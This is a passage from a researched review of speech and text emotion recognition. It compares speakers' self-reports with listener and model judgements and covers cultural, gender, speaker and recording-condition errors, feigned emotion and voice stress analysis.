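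Part of the disagreement may come from how students use the rating scales. One student may call an ordinary day a 6 and another a 4, and with only 28 students these differences can matter a lot. Each student also gave one rating for two minutes of speech, and the feeling may have changed during that time. Comparing each monologue with the same student's usual rating and voice would show how much of the gap these factors explain.

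To better predict what speakers feel, El-Tawil and colleagues trained the models further on the self-reports in IEMOCAP. Longformer's scores on MuSE improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34 for valence and from 0.08 to 0.13 for activation, but WavLM's valence score fell from 0.26 to 0.04. The researchers suspect that WavLM learned cues from IEMOCAP's acted voices that natural speech lacks. A better test of this approach would need a large set of self-reports from natural speech.

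### Why IEMOCAP looks better

A developer looking at the IEMOCAP columns of the table would be far more hopeful. WavLM's CCC for self-reported activation is 0.53 there, and listeners agree with speakers at 0.56 for activation and 0.78 for valence.

El-Tawil and colleagues attribute the closer agreement mainly to timing, since the IEMOCAP performers rated themselves later, while watching their own recordings.

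Two other differences affect the results in the same direction. Performers make emotions easy to hear, and they know what a scene was about when they rate it. They also rated short segments, averaging 4.3 seconds, so each rating describes the same speech that the listeners and the model judged. The data can't separate these causes. MuSE is still the closer match for an assistant whose users speak as themselves, although few users talk for two minutes without interruption.

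Better models could predict the performers' self-reported valence in IEMOCAP more accurately. Listeners' valence ratings agree with the performers' at 0.78, while no model in the study exceeded 0.42, so the recordings contain evidence about self-reported valence that listeners use but these models don't.

### When the subject matters to the speaker

El-Tawil and colleagues also looked for conditions under which self-reports are easier to predict. Drawing on appraisal theory, they expected people to show their feelings more openly when talking about something important to them.

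They asked gpt-oss-20B to rate the personal significance of each sample from 1 to 5, based on factors such as whether the speaker was describing something real or hypothetical, and personal or external. They calculated the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) for valence separately at each level. On MuSE, gpt-oss-20B's own valence predictions scored about 0.8 at level 5 and 0.49 at level 4, but close to zero at levels 1 and 2. On IEMOCAP the scores were about 0.7, 0.65 and 0.25. They left out activation because the models could not predict it reliably.

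If this result holds up, an assistant could estimate how significant a user's words are without knowing how the user feels. It could then act on its guess about valence when someone describes losing a job, and ignore the guess when the same person asks about train times.

This result calls for caution because gpt-oss-20B both rated the significance of the monologues and made the best predictions. It may rate a monologue as significant when the speaker states her feelings plainly, in which case the finding would be that explicit language is easy to interpret. The researchers checked a random tenth of the ratings for obvious errors, which would not reveal this problem, and they recommend using expert ratings in future. However, one version of Longformer and one of ModernBERT did about as well as gpt-oss-20B on the most significant MuSE samples without having produced the ratings, so the result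 is less likely to be a quirk of one model. But both encoders also work from the words, so explicit language could have helped them too.

The groups may also be small. The paper's text gives no group sizes, but 273 monologues across five levels is an average of about 55 per level. A correlation of 0.8 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.88 with 55 independent monologues, and about 0.55 to 0.92 with 20. The true intervals are probably wider, because many of the monologues came from the same students.

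The CCC can also rise without any improvement in the predictions. If a model's outputs equal the self-reports plus random errors, then

CCC = 2 × var(self-reports) / [2 × var(self-reports) + var(errors)]

If the errors have a standard deviation of one point, the CCC is 0.33 for a group whose self-reports have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and 0.82 for a group whose self-reports have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. People discussing important events may well report stronger feelings, both good and bad, which would widen the spread of their self-reports. El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no correlation between significance and valence (0.01 on MuSE and −0.14 on IEMOCAP). This doesn't rule out a wider spread, because very pleasant and very unpleasant monologues could both have high significance and cancel each other out in the correlation. Reporting the average error at each level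 of significance would show whether the errors differ in size.

### Authors and their readers

Researchers can make a similar comparison for text by asking people which emotions they expressed in their social media posts. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues collected 729 posts from 123 authors in the United States. Each author submitted posts from the previous year and marked every emotion in them, choosing from a list of 27 emotions plus neutral. More than half of the posts included images.

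Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed on at least two of these. Five language models also labelled the posts: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers took the majority label in each group and compared it with the author's own label.

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Macro-F1 with seven broad emotions |
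|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Readers similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Other readers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |

The language models lead because of higher recall, meaning that they found more of the authors' emotions, but their labels were no more likely to be correct than those of similar readers. Majority voting probably contributes to this, because an emotion counts only if two of three readers pick it from a long list, and the readers agreed with each other less than the models did. The models' combined label was also neutral for only about one post, while authors marked about 46 as neutral. An assistant that similarly labels neutral text as emotional would respond to feelings that its user doesn't have.

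Some of the errors are near misses, such as mistaking excitement for joy. When Li and colleagues merged the emotions into seven broad groups, every score rose, but even the language models reached only 0.54. Readers who resembled the author had a small advantage. Telling the language models the author's age, gender and race made a statistically detectable difference that was too small to matter in practice.

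Agreement was highest on posts with explicit words such as "happy" or "thank you". One difficult post was "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove.", which its author had marked as love, excitement and optimism. Other difficult posts were Reddit replies that readers saw without the rest of the discussion. In many others, the author had chosen neutral although the wording seemed emotional.

All five models date from 2023 and 2024. Current models might score higher, but probably not much higher on the Reddit replies unless they were also given the rest of the discussion.

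These scores measure only indirectly how well anyone detects feelings. The writers labeled the emotions they believed they had expressed, which may differ from what they felt when writing, and some were labeling posts almost a year old. Li and colleagues also judged that 9.2% of the writers' labels had no reasonable basis in the post, but kept them because an outsider can't prove a writer wrong about her own emotion.

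### The dispute over expression and feeling

Psychologists have argued for decades about how much outward behaviour reveals about emotion, mostly using evidence from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed studies of six emotions in adults, children, people in small remote societies and people blind from birth. It found that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but not consistently enough for others to infer the emotion reliably from the face. Scowling is also not specific to anger, because people scowl when they are confused or concentrating.

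Barrett gave a rough figure in The Times' *Scientists frown at technology’s ability to read facial expressions* (2019): people scowl on about 25% of the occasions when they are angry. An invented example shows how an expression can be informative and still mislead. Suppose a person is angry 10% of the time, scowls during 25% of that time and scowls during 5% of the rest. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is angry when she scowls is

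(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 0.36

Anger is more than three times as likely when the person scowls, but software that labelled every scowl "angry" would mislabel 64% of them and miss three quarters of the times the person was angry.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors posing in response to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotion categories, the actors' facial expressions were moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario.

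Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) defend the reliability of facial expressions in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*. They argue that older studies looked for too few emotions and for single, fixed faces. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported their feelings by choosing from 34 emotions. The researchers then used the average facial reaction to each video to predict the average self-report. The correlations were 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan, and faces carried information about at least 12 distinct kinds of experience.

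The predictions were only modestly accurate when they used individual reactions, which captured 14.5% of the variance in the average expression in the United States and 3.1% in Japan. Averaging cancels out individual differences and leaves the video's typical effect. A film studio could use such averages to learn which scenes frighten an audience, but an assistant has to infer how one particular user feels.

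The study's instructions probably made the faces more informative than usual. Some people in a pilot said they had suppressed their reactions, so the researchers told later participants to use their faces expressively and let others understand their feelings. Feelings are easier to judge when people are trying to communicate them. The first affiliation on the paper is Hume AI, which develops software for measuring emotional expression and so has a commercial interest in the result.

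The two sides disagree less about individuals than their headlines suggest. Barrett and colleagues quote Dacher Keltner, a co-author of the 2024 study and a leading defender of distinct emotional expressions, who wrote with a colleague that no set of facial movements or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with every experience of an emotion. The two sides disagree about why expressions vary. In the basic-emotion approach, anger has a typical expression, and people depart from it because of manners, culture or an effort to control themselves. Barrett and colleagues describe theories in which the variation is part of the emotion itself, so an angry person may scowl, smile or stay still depending on what would help her in that situation.

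Appraisal theorists instead propose that particular facial movements follow from particular evaluations of an event, as *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes. Someone who finds an event unexpected might raise her eyebrows whether she is then delighted or afraid. On this account, observers first infer the evaluations and then the emotion, so software might do better to estimate whether the person found an event unexpected or unwelcome than to label the emotion directly.

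These studies of faces can't establish whether voices reveal more or less than faces do. The MuSE results are direct evidence about voices, and for activation they fit the cautious side of the dispute. But they come from 28 students at one university, recorded in a laboratory task.

### Which standard to use

Self-report is the usual standard for felt emotion because nothing better is available. Barrett and colleagues find no bodily or brain measure that consistently identifies a particular emotion. In anger, for example, skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers who look for a bodily sign of anger must also decide when a participant is angry, and most rely on the participant's word or their own assumption.

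Self-reports can be mistaken or insincere. When a student's rating differs from the listeners' ratings in MuSE, no third measurement can establish who was right. The low scores therefore show that listeners can't predict what students report, which is slightly weaker than showing that listeners can't tell what students feel.

For many purposes, perceived emotion is the right target. A candidate rehearsing for a job interview may want to know whether she sounds nervous, and her listeners are the authority on that. Giordano and colleagues give the example of a search engine that finds recordings by how they are likely to sound to users. An archive of performances might instead index the emotion each actor intended. Each system can be accurate for its purpose if its developers test it against the matching labels, perceived emotion for the search engine and intended emotion for the archive.

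An assistant can reasonably aim to notice what an attentive listener would notice, since human helpers work from the same evidence. Its wording should claim no more than that. "You sound frustrated" describes the voice, and listeners' ratings can support it, whereas "You are frustrated" is a claim the user is better placed to judge. Unlike a classifier working through stored recordings, the assistant can also ask the user how she feels.

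## Errors across languages, speakers and recordings

How well attentive listeners recognize emotion in a voice depends on who is speaking. In *Cultural differences in vocal expression analysis*, Zhang and Pell (2022) played posed recordings to 24 Canadians and 23 people from mainland China who had recently moved to Montreal. Speakers of English, Mandarin and Hindi had said nonsense sentences such as "I nestered the flugs" in an angry, fearful, happy or sad voice, so the words did not reveal the emotion. The listeners chose between those four emotions and neutral, and were right about 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

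Both groups did best in their own language. The table's corrected score is recall multiplied by precision, so a listener can't raise it by answering "sad" to everything.

| Listeners | English voices | Mandarin voices | Hindi voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.44 |

The 60% seems to come from the overall averages, 0.57 for the Canadians and 0.61 for the Chinese. If so, the share of correct answers was at least that high, since multiplying recall by precision can't raise it.

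People recognise emotions more accurately in voices from their own culture, a pattern psychologists call the in-group advantage. The advantage was especially large for mildly happy Mandarin voices, on which the Chinese listeners scored 0.69 and the Canadians 0.23. The low scores for Hindi are probably also due to less clear recordings. In earlier tests, native Hindi speakers identified only 70% of the Hindi recordings, while native speakers of Mandarin and English identified 85% and 90% of theirs.

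Cultural distance seems to matter more than language alone. In *Recognition of emotions in German laughter across cultures*, listeners from Poland and the UK were on average 6% more accurate than listeners from India and Hong Kong. *Cultural differences in vocal emotion recognition* (Cosme, Tavares and colleagues, 2021) compared students in Portugal and Guinea-Bissau, who share a language and had similar levels of education. The students from Guinea-Bissau were much less accurate, by about 1.8 standard deviations, at recognizing emotions in wordless sounds made by Portuguese speakers. The study used no sounds from Guinea-Bissau, so it can't show whether those would reverse the result.

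### Motivation or a learned dialect

One explanation for the in-group advantage is that people may try harder to understand members of their own group. Another is that each culture teaches its members slightly different ways of expressing an emotion, much like dialects of a language.

*The role of motivation and cultural dialects in the in-group advantage* (Sauter, 2013) tested whether people recognise emotions better in voices from their own culture because they are more motivated to, or because cultures express emotions differently. Twenty-nine Dutch students heard two sets of sounds such as cheers, laughs and sighs. They were told that one set was Dutch and the other foreign, but each was half Dutch and half Namibian. The students recognised emotions more accurately in the Dutch sounds, and their beliefs about where the sounds came from made no detectable difference. In another experiment,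 Dutch listeners could not tell where such sounds came from, but they still understood the Dutch ones better than the Namibian ones.

These results support the dialect explanation, at least for wordless sounds. Sauter notes that she did not emphasise group membership and that studies of faces have found an effect of motivation, so motivation may matter when listeners know and care where a speaker comes from. A classifier doesn't have this motivation, but it can still learn a dialect because its training recordings come from particular speakers and its labels from particular listeners.

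### Why listening tests overstate accuracy

Posed recordings are easier to judge than ordinary speech, partly because researchers select the clearest ones, while ordinary speech, such as a phone call, isn't screened for clarity. Zhang and Pell, for example, used the recordings in which native listeners had best recognised the emotion.

Listeners also score higher when they choose from a short list of answers. A listener who can hear only that a voice is unpleasant and excited can narrow the five options to anger and fear and guess correctly half the time. *Cross-cultural decoding of positive and negative non-linguistic emotion vocalizations* (Laukka, Elfenbein and colleagues, 2013) offered nine options. Swedish listeners heard wordless sounds by actors from India, Kenya, Singapore and the United States, and identified 39% of the positive emotions and 45% of the negative ones (chance was 11%).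 They recognised relief 70% of the time but pride only 22%. The listeners still had some help, because they judged positive and negative emotions separately and so knew in advance which kind they would hear.

Accuracy can fall much further when people have to name emotions in their own words. Cosme and colleagues describe a study in which Himba listeners in Namibia named the emotions in English speakers' sounds and did better than chance only for amusement. Differences in schooling and language may explain part of that result.

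### Classifiers on unfamiliar recordings

Classifiers also become less accurate when recordings differ from their training data. In *Rethinking Cross-Corpus Speech Emotion Recognition Benchmarking*, Phukan, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) compared eight pretrained speech encoders on five corpora of acted speech, two in English and one each in German, Greek and Mexican Spanish. They trained small classifiers on each corpus and tested them on all five. The best encoder was TRILLsson, which was trained to capture features of speech other than the words. Its macro-F1 averaged 0.91 when the training and test clips came from the same corpus, but 0.60 across the 20 pairings of different corpora.

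Much of that drop has little to do with language, because corpora also differ in their actors, sentences, microphones and style of acting, and any of these can mislead a classifier. A TRILLsson classifier trained on the Greek corpus scored 0.91 on the German one, not far below the 0.98 of a classifier trained on the German corpus. A WavLM classifier trained on CREMA-D, an English corpus, scored only 0.27 on RAVDESS, which is also in English, while one trained on RAVDESS scored 0.81. TRILLsson's cross-corpus scores were lowest on the Mexican recordings, which are single words.

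*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* comes closer to isolating the effect of language because its English and Taiwanese Mandarin corpora both contain natural speech and share a labelling procedure. On Mandarin development clips, a WavLM model trained on about 100 hours of English mostly had CCCs 0.05 to 0.1 lower than one trained on about 100 hours of Mandarin.

Further training on 10 to 20 hours of Mandarin closed the gap. On the test clips, the English model reached 0.548 for activation after 10 hours, compared with 0.554 for the model trained only on Mandarin. For valence, it needed 20 hours to reach 0.274, compared with 0.271. Labelling even 10 hours takes roughly 15,000 to 24,000 judgements, since there are 4,873 clips and each needs three to five raters. An operator would also gain little from matching a valence score as low as 0.27. The researchers suspect that valence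 was hard to predict in Mandarin because WavLM's original training speech was mostly English.

Adapting a classifier without new labels would take less work, but it doesn't seem to work well for the most important change, between acted and natural speech. *Test-Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) tested methods that adjust a classifier as it processes unfamiliar speech. Even the best method brought only a minimal improvement for that change. The researchers suggest that such methods suit changes that affect every recording in the same way, whereas acted and natural emotion differ less consistently.

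Detectors trained on synthetic speech can also fail on human speech. *I'm Fine, But My Voice Isn't* (2026) describes a detector of mismatches between words and voice that scored an F1 of 0.736 on synthetic English journal entries. On three corpora of human speech it scored 0.512, 0.362 and 0.335, where guessing would score 0.500, 0.333 and 0.333. Software generated the labels for the first two corpora, so some apparent errors may be faults in the labels. The third corpus came with its own labels, and the detector did no better on it.

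People may cope with a new language better than software does. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites a 2013 experiment in which a change of language affected human listeners less than it affected an older type of classifier.

### Differences between women and men

The largest recent comparison of audio language models by speaker gender is in *ERM-MinMaxGAP* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). It used 3,000 test clips from an English, German and Japanese dataset based on MELD, a collection of dialogue from *Friends*. The gap in the table is the absolute difference in accuracy between female and male speakers, in percentage points.

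| Model | Accuracy, speech only | Gap | Accuracy, speech and transcript | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 33.3% | 4.7 | 30.8% | 3.4 |
| Voxtral Mini 3B | 44.5% | 5.2 | 55.0% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o mini audio | 44.6% | 4.0 | 51.8% | 5.3 |
| Kimi-Audio | 40.0% | 3.6 | 42.6% | 3.3 |
| Ultravox 0.4 | 25.3% | 1.1 | 30.8% | 4.4 |

With about 1,500 clips per gender, chance can easily produce a gap of up to 3.6 points, and most of these gaps are at or only slightly above that level. A few actors also speak most of the lines in *Friends*, so a model's poor accuracy on one of them can look like a gender gap. Adding a transcript narrowed the gap for three models and widened it for two.

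Other studies also find differences between men and women, but not always in the same direction. *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers* (2025) found that a classifier built on Whisper scored lower for women on two test sets. On a measure based on recall, it scored 45.8 for women and 50.4 for men on one set, and 28.6 for women and 44.8 for men on the other. Its training data came mostly from men, which probably contributed to the gap. In *Is It Still Fair?* (2025), one method scored 64 for men and 48 for women on happiness, but 46 for men and 66 for women on sadness, so an average over all emotions could hide both differences.

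Researchers have reduced such gaps, though seldom by much. *CO-VADA* (2025) uses voice conversion to alter some training recordings. This cut the male–female gap in recall from 0.278 to 0.233 and left macro-F1 almost unchanged (0.651 before, 0.653 after). Pang and colleagues instead penalised their model during training when its errors differed between women and men. With a strong fixed penalty, the average of their four gap measures fell from 5.0 to 2.5 points, but largely because the model became worse overall, with weighted F1 falling from 47.5% to 29.7%. An adjustable penalty avoided this loss but reduced the average gap only to 4.3 points.

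### Age, accent and atypical speech

We can't infer error rates by age, accent, first language or speech condition from results for women and men. There are reasons to expect errors in each case, but those reasons don't establish how large the errors are.

A person speaking a second language may keep some of the intonation of the first, and the listening studies suggest that this could mislead a classifier trained on native speakers. Accents can also cause errors in systems that rely on transcripts, because a mistranscribed word can change the inferred emotion. Pang and colleagues cite studies of commercial and English speech recognition that found that accuracy differed by race and dialect.

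Age and illness can change the cues that classifiers use. The *DementiaBank-Emotion* guidelines treat a quiet, monotonous voice as a sign of sadness, but Parkinson's disease can make a person sound that way whatever they feel. Some autistic people speak with a flatter or more variable pitch than listeners expect, and a classifier might label the flat voice "sad" and the variable one "excited".

To measure these errors, an operator needs recordings from the people it serves, preferably with their own reports of how they felt. Labels from outside listeners could hide these errors, because the listeners may also mistake a monotonous voice for a sad one.

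### Telephone sound, noise and short turns

Telephone lines remove the lowest and highest frequencies of a voice and compress the rest, but in one test this made little difference to how accurately models detected frustration. Michael, Ellis and colleagues (2026) put acted recordings from IEMOCAP through a simulated telephone line in *Does the Voice Matter?*, a study of real patients talking to an automated clinical caller after eye treatment. One model's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, to 82.2%, while another's rose by about three points, to 83.3%. The simulation did not include a bad connection.

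Three models scored an average of 8.1 points lower on 150 patient turns from six calls than on acted turns of similar length (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 15.6). The patients also often said very little at a time. About 59% of their turns in more than 2,000 calls were one or two words long, compared with 13% of the turns in IEMOCAP.

A single word contains little evidence of emotion in either its wording or its delivery. In a larger set of 30 calls, listeners had marked 39 one-word turns as frustrated. Five models that read only the transcripts each found just three or four of them, since "No" looks the same however the patient says it. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 when it received the audio and was told to attend to delivery, but it also flagged 77 of the 278 one-word turns not marked as frustrated, so only 23 of its 100 flags were correct. It found four with a more general instruction. The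 newer Gemini 3.8 Flash found only four even when told to attend to delivery.

Brief recordings also make acoustic measurements unstable. When the researchers cut half-second pieces from longer turns, none of 88 standard acoustic features met their threshold for consistency from piece to piece. A classifier built on WavLM and trained on the calls reached 71.6% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on frustrated and other turns) across the 30 calls, about the same as the best language model. But it still missed all 18 frustrated one-word turns in the 24 calls added to the original six.

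People seemed to find short turns about as easy to judge as long ones. On the six original calls, three annotators agreed unanimously on 75% of one-word turns and 79% of turns with more than ten words. But they could listen to the surrounding conversation, while the models usually judged each turn alone. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was also given the automated caller's previous turn, it found 15 of the 21 frustrated one-word turns in those calls, up from 13. Most of the paper's authors work at Ufonia, a London company. The recordings are not public, so other researchers can't repeat the tests on the same calls.

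Background noise differs from telephone sound in that it changes from moment to moment. A passing lorry can drown out a sigh, and people in a noisy room speak louder and at a higher pitch, which a classifier can mistake for excitement. A classifier trained only on MSP-Podcast, which leaves out noisy clips, has learned from few noisy examples. Operators can measure the effect by mixing recorded noise into labelled clips and comparing the scores, much as Michael and colleagues tested telephone sound.

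### Mistaking a person's usual voice for an emotion

Even in a quiet room, a classifier may repeatedly misjudge the same person's emotions if it compares their voice with an average over strangers. Suppose two women each say "fine" at a pitch of 230 Hz, but one normally speaks at around 220 Hz and the other at around 180 Hz. The pitch is ordinary for the first and high for the second, but the classifier treats it as equal evidence of excitement in both. It may also label someone with a naturally loud voice as angry on every call.

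Common testing methods can hide this weakness. If clips from the same actor appear in both the training and test data, the classifier is tested on a voice it was trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* (Baah-Mensah and Owusu, 2026) retested seven published classifiers, first with speakers who appeared in both sets and then with speakers who were absent from the training data.

| Classifier | Corpus | Shared speakers | New speakers |
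|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | Emo-DB, 10 German speakers | 96.8% | 89.9% |
| Frozen wav2vec 2.0 | RAVDESS, 24 speakers | 84.7% | 70.8% |
| EmoFormer | RAVDESS, 24 speakers | 91.5% | 55.2% |
| EmoFormer | EARS, 107 speakers | 80.4% | 49.6% |
| Convolutional network | SAVEE, 4 speakers | 88.1% | 25.0% |

Across 21 combinations of classifier and corpus, accuracy fell by 6.9 to 63.1 points. Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the drop to classifiers memorising speakers. Recognising an actor can't be enough to identify the emotion, because each actor performed every emotion. The classifiers more likely learned how particular actors sound when angry or sad, which doesn't carry over to other people.

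Some of the drop has other causes. Setting speakers aside left very few in SAVEE for training, and some of the original tests included altered copies of training clips. Having the same speakers in training and test data may also have raised the same-corpus scores of Phukan and colleagues. If so, new voices account for part of the drop the team found between corpora.

An operator can reduce the problem by comparing each measurement with the person's own baseline:

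calibrated value = (measurement − person's average) / person's standard deviation

If one woman's pitch averages 220 Hz and another's averages 180 Hz, both with a standard deviation of 20 Hz, then 230 Hz is 0.5 standard deviations above average for the first and 2.5 for the second. Developers can apply the same calculation to the numbers in a speech encoder's vectors.

Calibrating to each speaker removed about a third of a classifier's errors in a 2021 study by Pepino and colleagues, cited by Baah-Mensah and Owusu. The wav2vec 2.0 classifier identified the emotions of new speakers in the RAVDESS dataset with 75.7% accuracy when it used averages over all speakers, and 84.3% when it used averages for each speaker.

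A deployed system would probably gain less. The researchers calculated each actor's average from the test recordings, which contained a planned mix of emotions. A real customer may call only when something has gone wrong, so the system would treat her annoyed voice as her baseline. First-time callers have no baseline, and to build one the operator needs recordings from a range of ordinary conversations and has to know that the same person is speaking each time. A new phone or a heavy cold can also shift the measurements.

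Calibration also relies on everyone's voice changing in the same direction with a given emotion. If a man becomes quieter when he is angry, subtracting his average loudness will make him seem calmer to the system. To learn his pattern, the system would need earlier recordings of him and his own reports of how he felt in them.

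## Concealed and feigned emotion, and altered audio

People who use a real service may have something to gain by fooling an emotion classifier, unlike the speakers in most emotion corpora. A furious customer may keep her voice level because she needs a favour, and a calm one may shout because he has heard that angry callers reach a human sooner. Someone may also alter the recording or the classifier's training data.

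When a speaker hides or fakes a feeling, the sound is misleading, so even a classifier that matched human listeners perfectly could be wrong. A person would usually still judge the emotion in a recording correctly after a small change that makes the software fail.

### Acted and spontaneous emotion

If listeners could easily hear when a speaker was acting, a classifier might learn to do the same. Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, tested listeners with 80 excerpts from German radio interviews. Some interviewees were describing a loss or a threat, some were celebrating and others were verbally attacking someone. Forty-two trained actors and 39 people without professional training performed the same passages, working from a transcript and a description of the situation. The excerpts lasted about two seconds,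 and their words ("up to the crossbar", for example) gave no hint of the emotion. Thirty-two German speakers judged each one.

| Who was speaking | Listeners judged it authentic | Listeners named the right emotion (of four) |
|---|---|---|
| Radio interviewees | 72.7% | 46% |
| Trained actors | 42.5% | 45% |
| Untrained speakers | 50.9% | 43% |

The listeners tended to judge speech as authentic. They mistook half of the untrained speakers' performances for authentic speech, and for anger, fear and joy they were not detectably better than chance at recognizing these performances as acted. They recognized trained actors' performances more often, perhaps because of the articulation the actors had learned for the stage. If they heard equal numbers of authentic excerpts and untrained performances, these listeners would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

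In an earlier experiment, Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013, *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*) played the same radio excerpts and trained actors' versions to 120 people in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. The listeners were right 58.7% of the time. The Germans scored 62.4%, compared with about 57% for the Romanians and Indonesians, who spoke no German and had to judge by sound alone. Because both studies used the same recordings, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used different ones.

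"Authentic" also has a narrow meaning here, namely that nobody staged the interviews. Nobody measured what the interviewees felt, and they may have controlled their voices for the radio. The performers may have been reading aloud. Their pitch varied more (a standard deviation of 31 to 33 Hz, against 23 Hz in the interviews), and Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that reading could explain this as well as acting could.

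*The Mirror to Our Soul?* found a clearer difference between posed and spontaneous speech. Its researchers gathered 1,877 clips from 23 existing collections, and six raters scored each clip from 0 to 4 for how emotional it sounded. Posed clips averaged 1.58 and spontaneous ones 1.28, so the researchers chose 117 posed and spontaneous clips matched for intensity. They then asked 32 students to rate how genuine the emotion in each clip was, again from 0 to 4. Spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and posed clips 2.66.

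The students could therefore hear something besides intensity. But the posed emotions' average rating of 2.66 is above the middle of the scale, so on average the students thought them more genuine than not. The gap may also be partly due to the collections, which have different speakers and sentences. The German performers, by contrast, repeated the interviewees' own words.

Listeners do better with laughter. Pinheiro, Anikin and colleagues (2021) report in *Emotional authenticity modulates affective and social trait inferences from voices* that people can reliably tell spontaneous laughs from deliberate ones. Participants in *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* rated acted laughs and cries as less authentic than real ones. They also rated cries as less authentic than laughs overall, so listeners may doubt real crying more than real laughter. Anikin and Lima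 (2018) noted that little was known about authenticity in other wordless sounds, and compared 362 acted sounds with 427 authentic ones in *Perceptual and acoustic differences between authentic and acted nonverbal emotional vocalizations*.

An assistant mostly receives speech, which people control deliberately even when they are sincere. This may be why feigned emotion is harder to detect in a spoken sentence than in a laugh.

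### Why a classifier trained on actors may reward performance

A classifier trained on acted speech learns whatever distinguishes one requested emotion from another, including any exaggeration.

Suppose a classifier separates anger from neutral speech only by how much the pitch varies. In its training data, pitch varies by an average of 40 Hz for the angry actors and 20 Hz for the neutral ones, so it sets the boundary at 30 Hz. It would then label a truly angry customer whose pitch varies by 27 Hz "neutral", and a customer feigning anger at 38 Hz "angry". Real classifiers combine many cues, but they could make the same mistakes if actors exaggerate several of them.

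Human listeners show a similar pattern. In the 2013 study, Jürgens and colleagues found that listeners in all three countries recognised acted anger more accurately than authentic anger, but authentic sadness more accurately than acted sadness. Acted speech varies more in pitch, which could make listeners more likely to hear anger, because angry speech typically has lively pitch and sad speech has flat pitch.

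The same recordings also show that acted emotion need not be exaggerated. Listeners named the emotion about equally well in interviews and performances, and Jürgens and colleagues found no sign that the acoustic differences between emotions depended on who was speaking. Their performers re-enacted a described situation, and the trained actors were told not to use their stage voices. A corpus in which each actor says one fixed sentence in eight emotions may well encourage more exaggeration.

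Two studies of neural networks are relevant, though neither compares felt with feigned emotion. *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion* (2019) trained one network on natural speech and another on acted speech, and used an attention mechanism to show which speech sounds each relied on. These sounds differed significantly between the two networks, but the recordings came from two different datasets, so the speakers or recording conditions may explain some of the difference.

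*Learning Spontaneity to Improve Emotion Recognition In Speech* (2017) reports that software recognised emotion more easily in the spontaneous parts of IEMOCAP than in the scripted parts. Telling the emotion classifier which kind of speech it was processing improved its results significantly. But performers improvised the "spontaneous" parts, so the software had learned to tell improvisation from a script. That would not help it tell a sincere customer from one who is pretending, because both would be improvising.

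WavLM's valence score on MuSE fell after further training on IEMOCAP, which may be another sign of the problem. Researchers could test directly whether a classifier gives higher scores to performed emotion by recording the same people when they report being angry and when they are pretending to be, then comparing the scores.

### Hiding and feigning in front of a machine

Someone who suppresses a feeling weakens the cues that a classifier uses and may produce new ones, such as a slow, careful delivery that sounds calm. People suppress feelings even when little is at stake, as some participants did in the pilot for the webcam study by Cowen and colleagues. Voices can also fail to show a feeling that the speaker isn't trying to hide. In MuSE, listeners couldn't predict how excited the students said they felt, even though nobody had asked the students to conceal anything.

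People have a reason to feign emotion when an operator acts on the emotion a system infers. Suppose that 20% of callers to a hypothetical call centre are angry, and that the software flags 60% of those who show their anger, 10% of those who hide it and 5% of calm callers. If the software flags calm callers who feign anger as often as those who show real anger, feigning raises a calm caller's chance of being flagged from 5% to 60%.

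| What callers do | Share of flagged callers who are angry | Share of unflagged callers who are angry |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody hides or feigns anger | 75% | 10% |
| Half of the angry callers hide it | 64% | 15% |
| In addition, a tenth of the calm callers feign anger | 45% | 15% |

The software is the same in all three rows. An operator who tested it on last year's calls would get the 75% shown in the first column and could miss the later drop, because last year's callers had no reason to pretend.

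Anyone can feign anger in text by typing "I am absolutely furious". Several audio language models are almost as easy to mislead. Luo, Lu and Salam found that these models judged mild frustration almost entirely by the words, so a user can feign it without sounding frustrated. If a frustrated user says politely that everything is fine, the models will probably miss the frustration.

How many people try to mislead a system is a separate question from whether they can. An operator could estimate the number by giving angry-sounding callers faster service on some randomly chosen phone lines and telling callers about it. The other lines would keep the ordinary queue. If many more callers sound angry on the lines with faster service, the extra anger is probably a response to the reward, although some of it could be real annoyance at the policy.

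### What voice stress analysis claims to measure

Lie detection by voice is the oldest test of whether software can infer the emotions of someone who has a reason to mislead it. Companies have sold voice stress analysers since the early 1970s. *Assessing the Validity of Voice Stress Analysis Tools in a Jail Setting* (Damphousse, Pointon and colleagues, 2007) traces the idea to a 1971 article by Lippold on micro-tremors, which are tiny oscillations in contracting muscles. Developers reasoned that lying causes stress, that stress changes the tremor in the voice muscles, and that software can measure the change.

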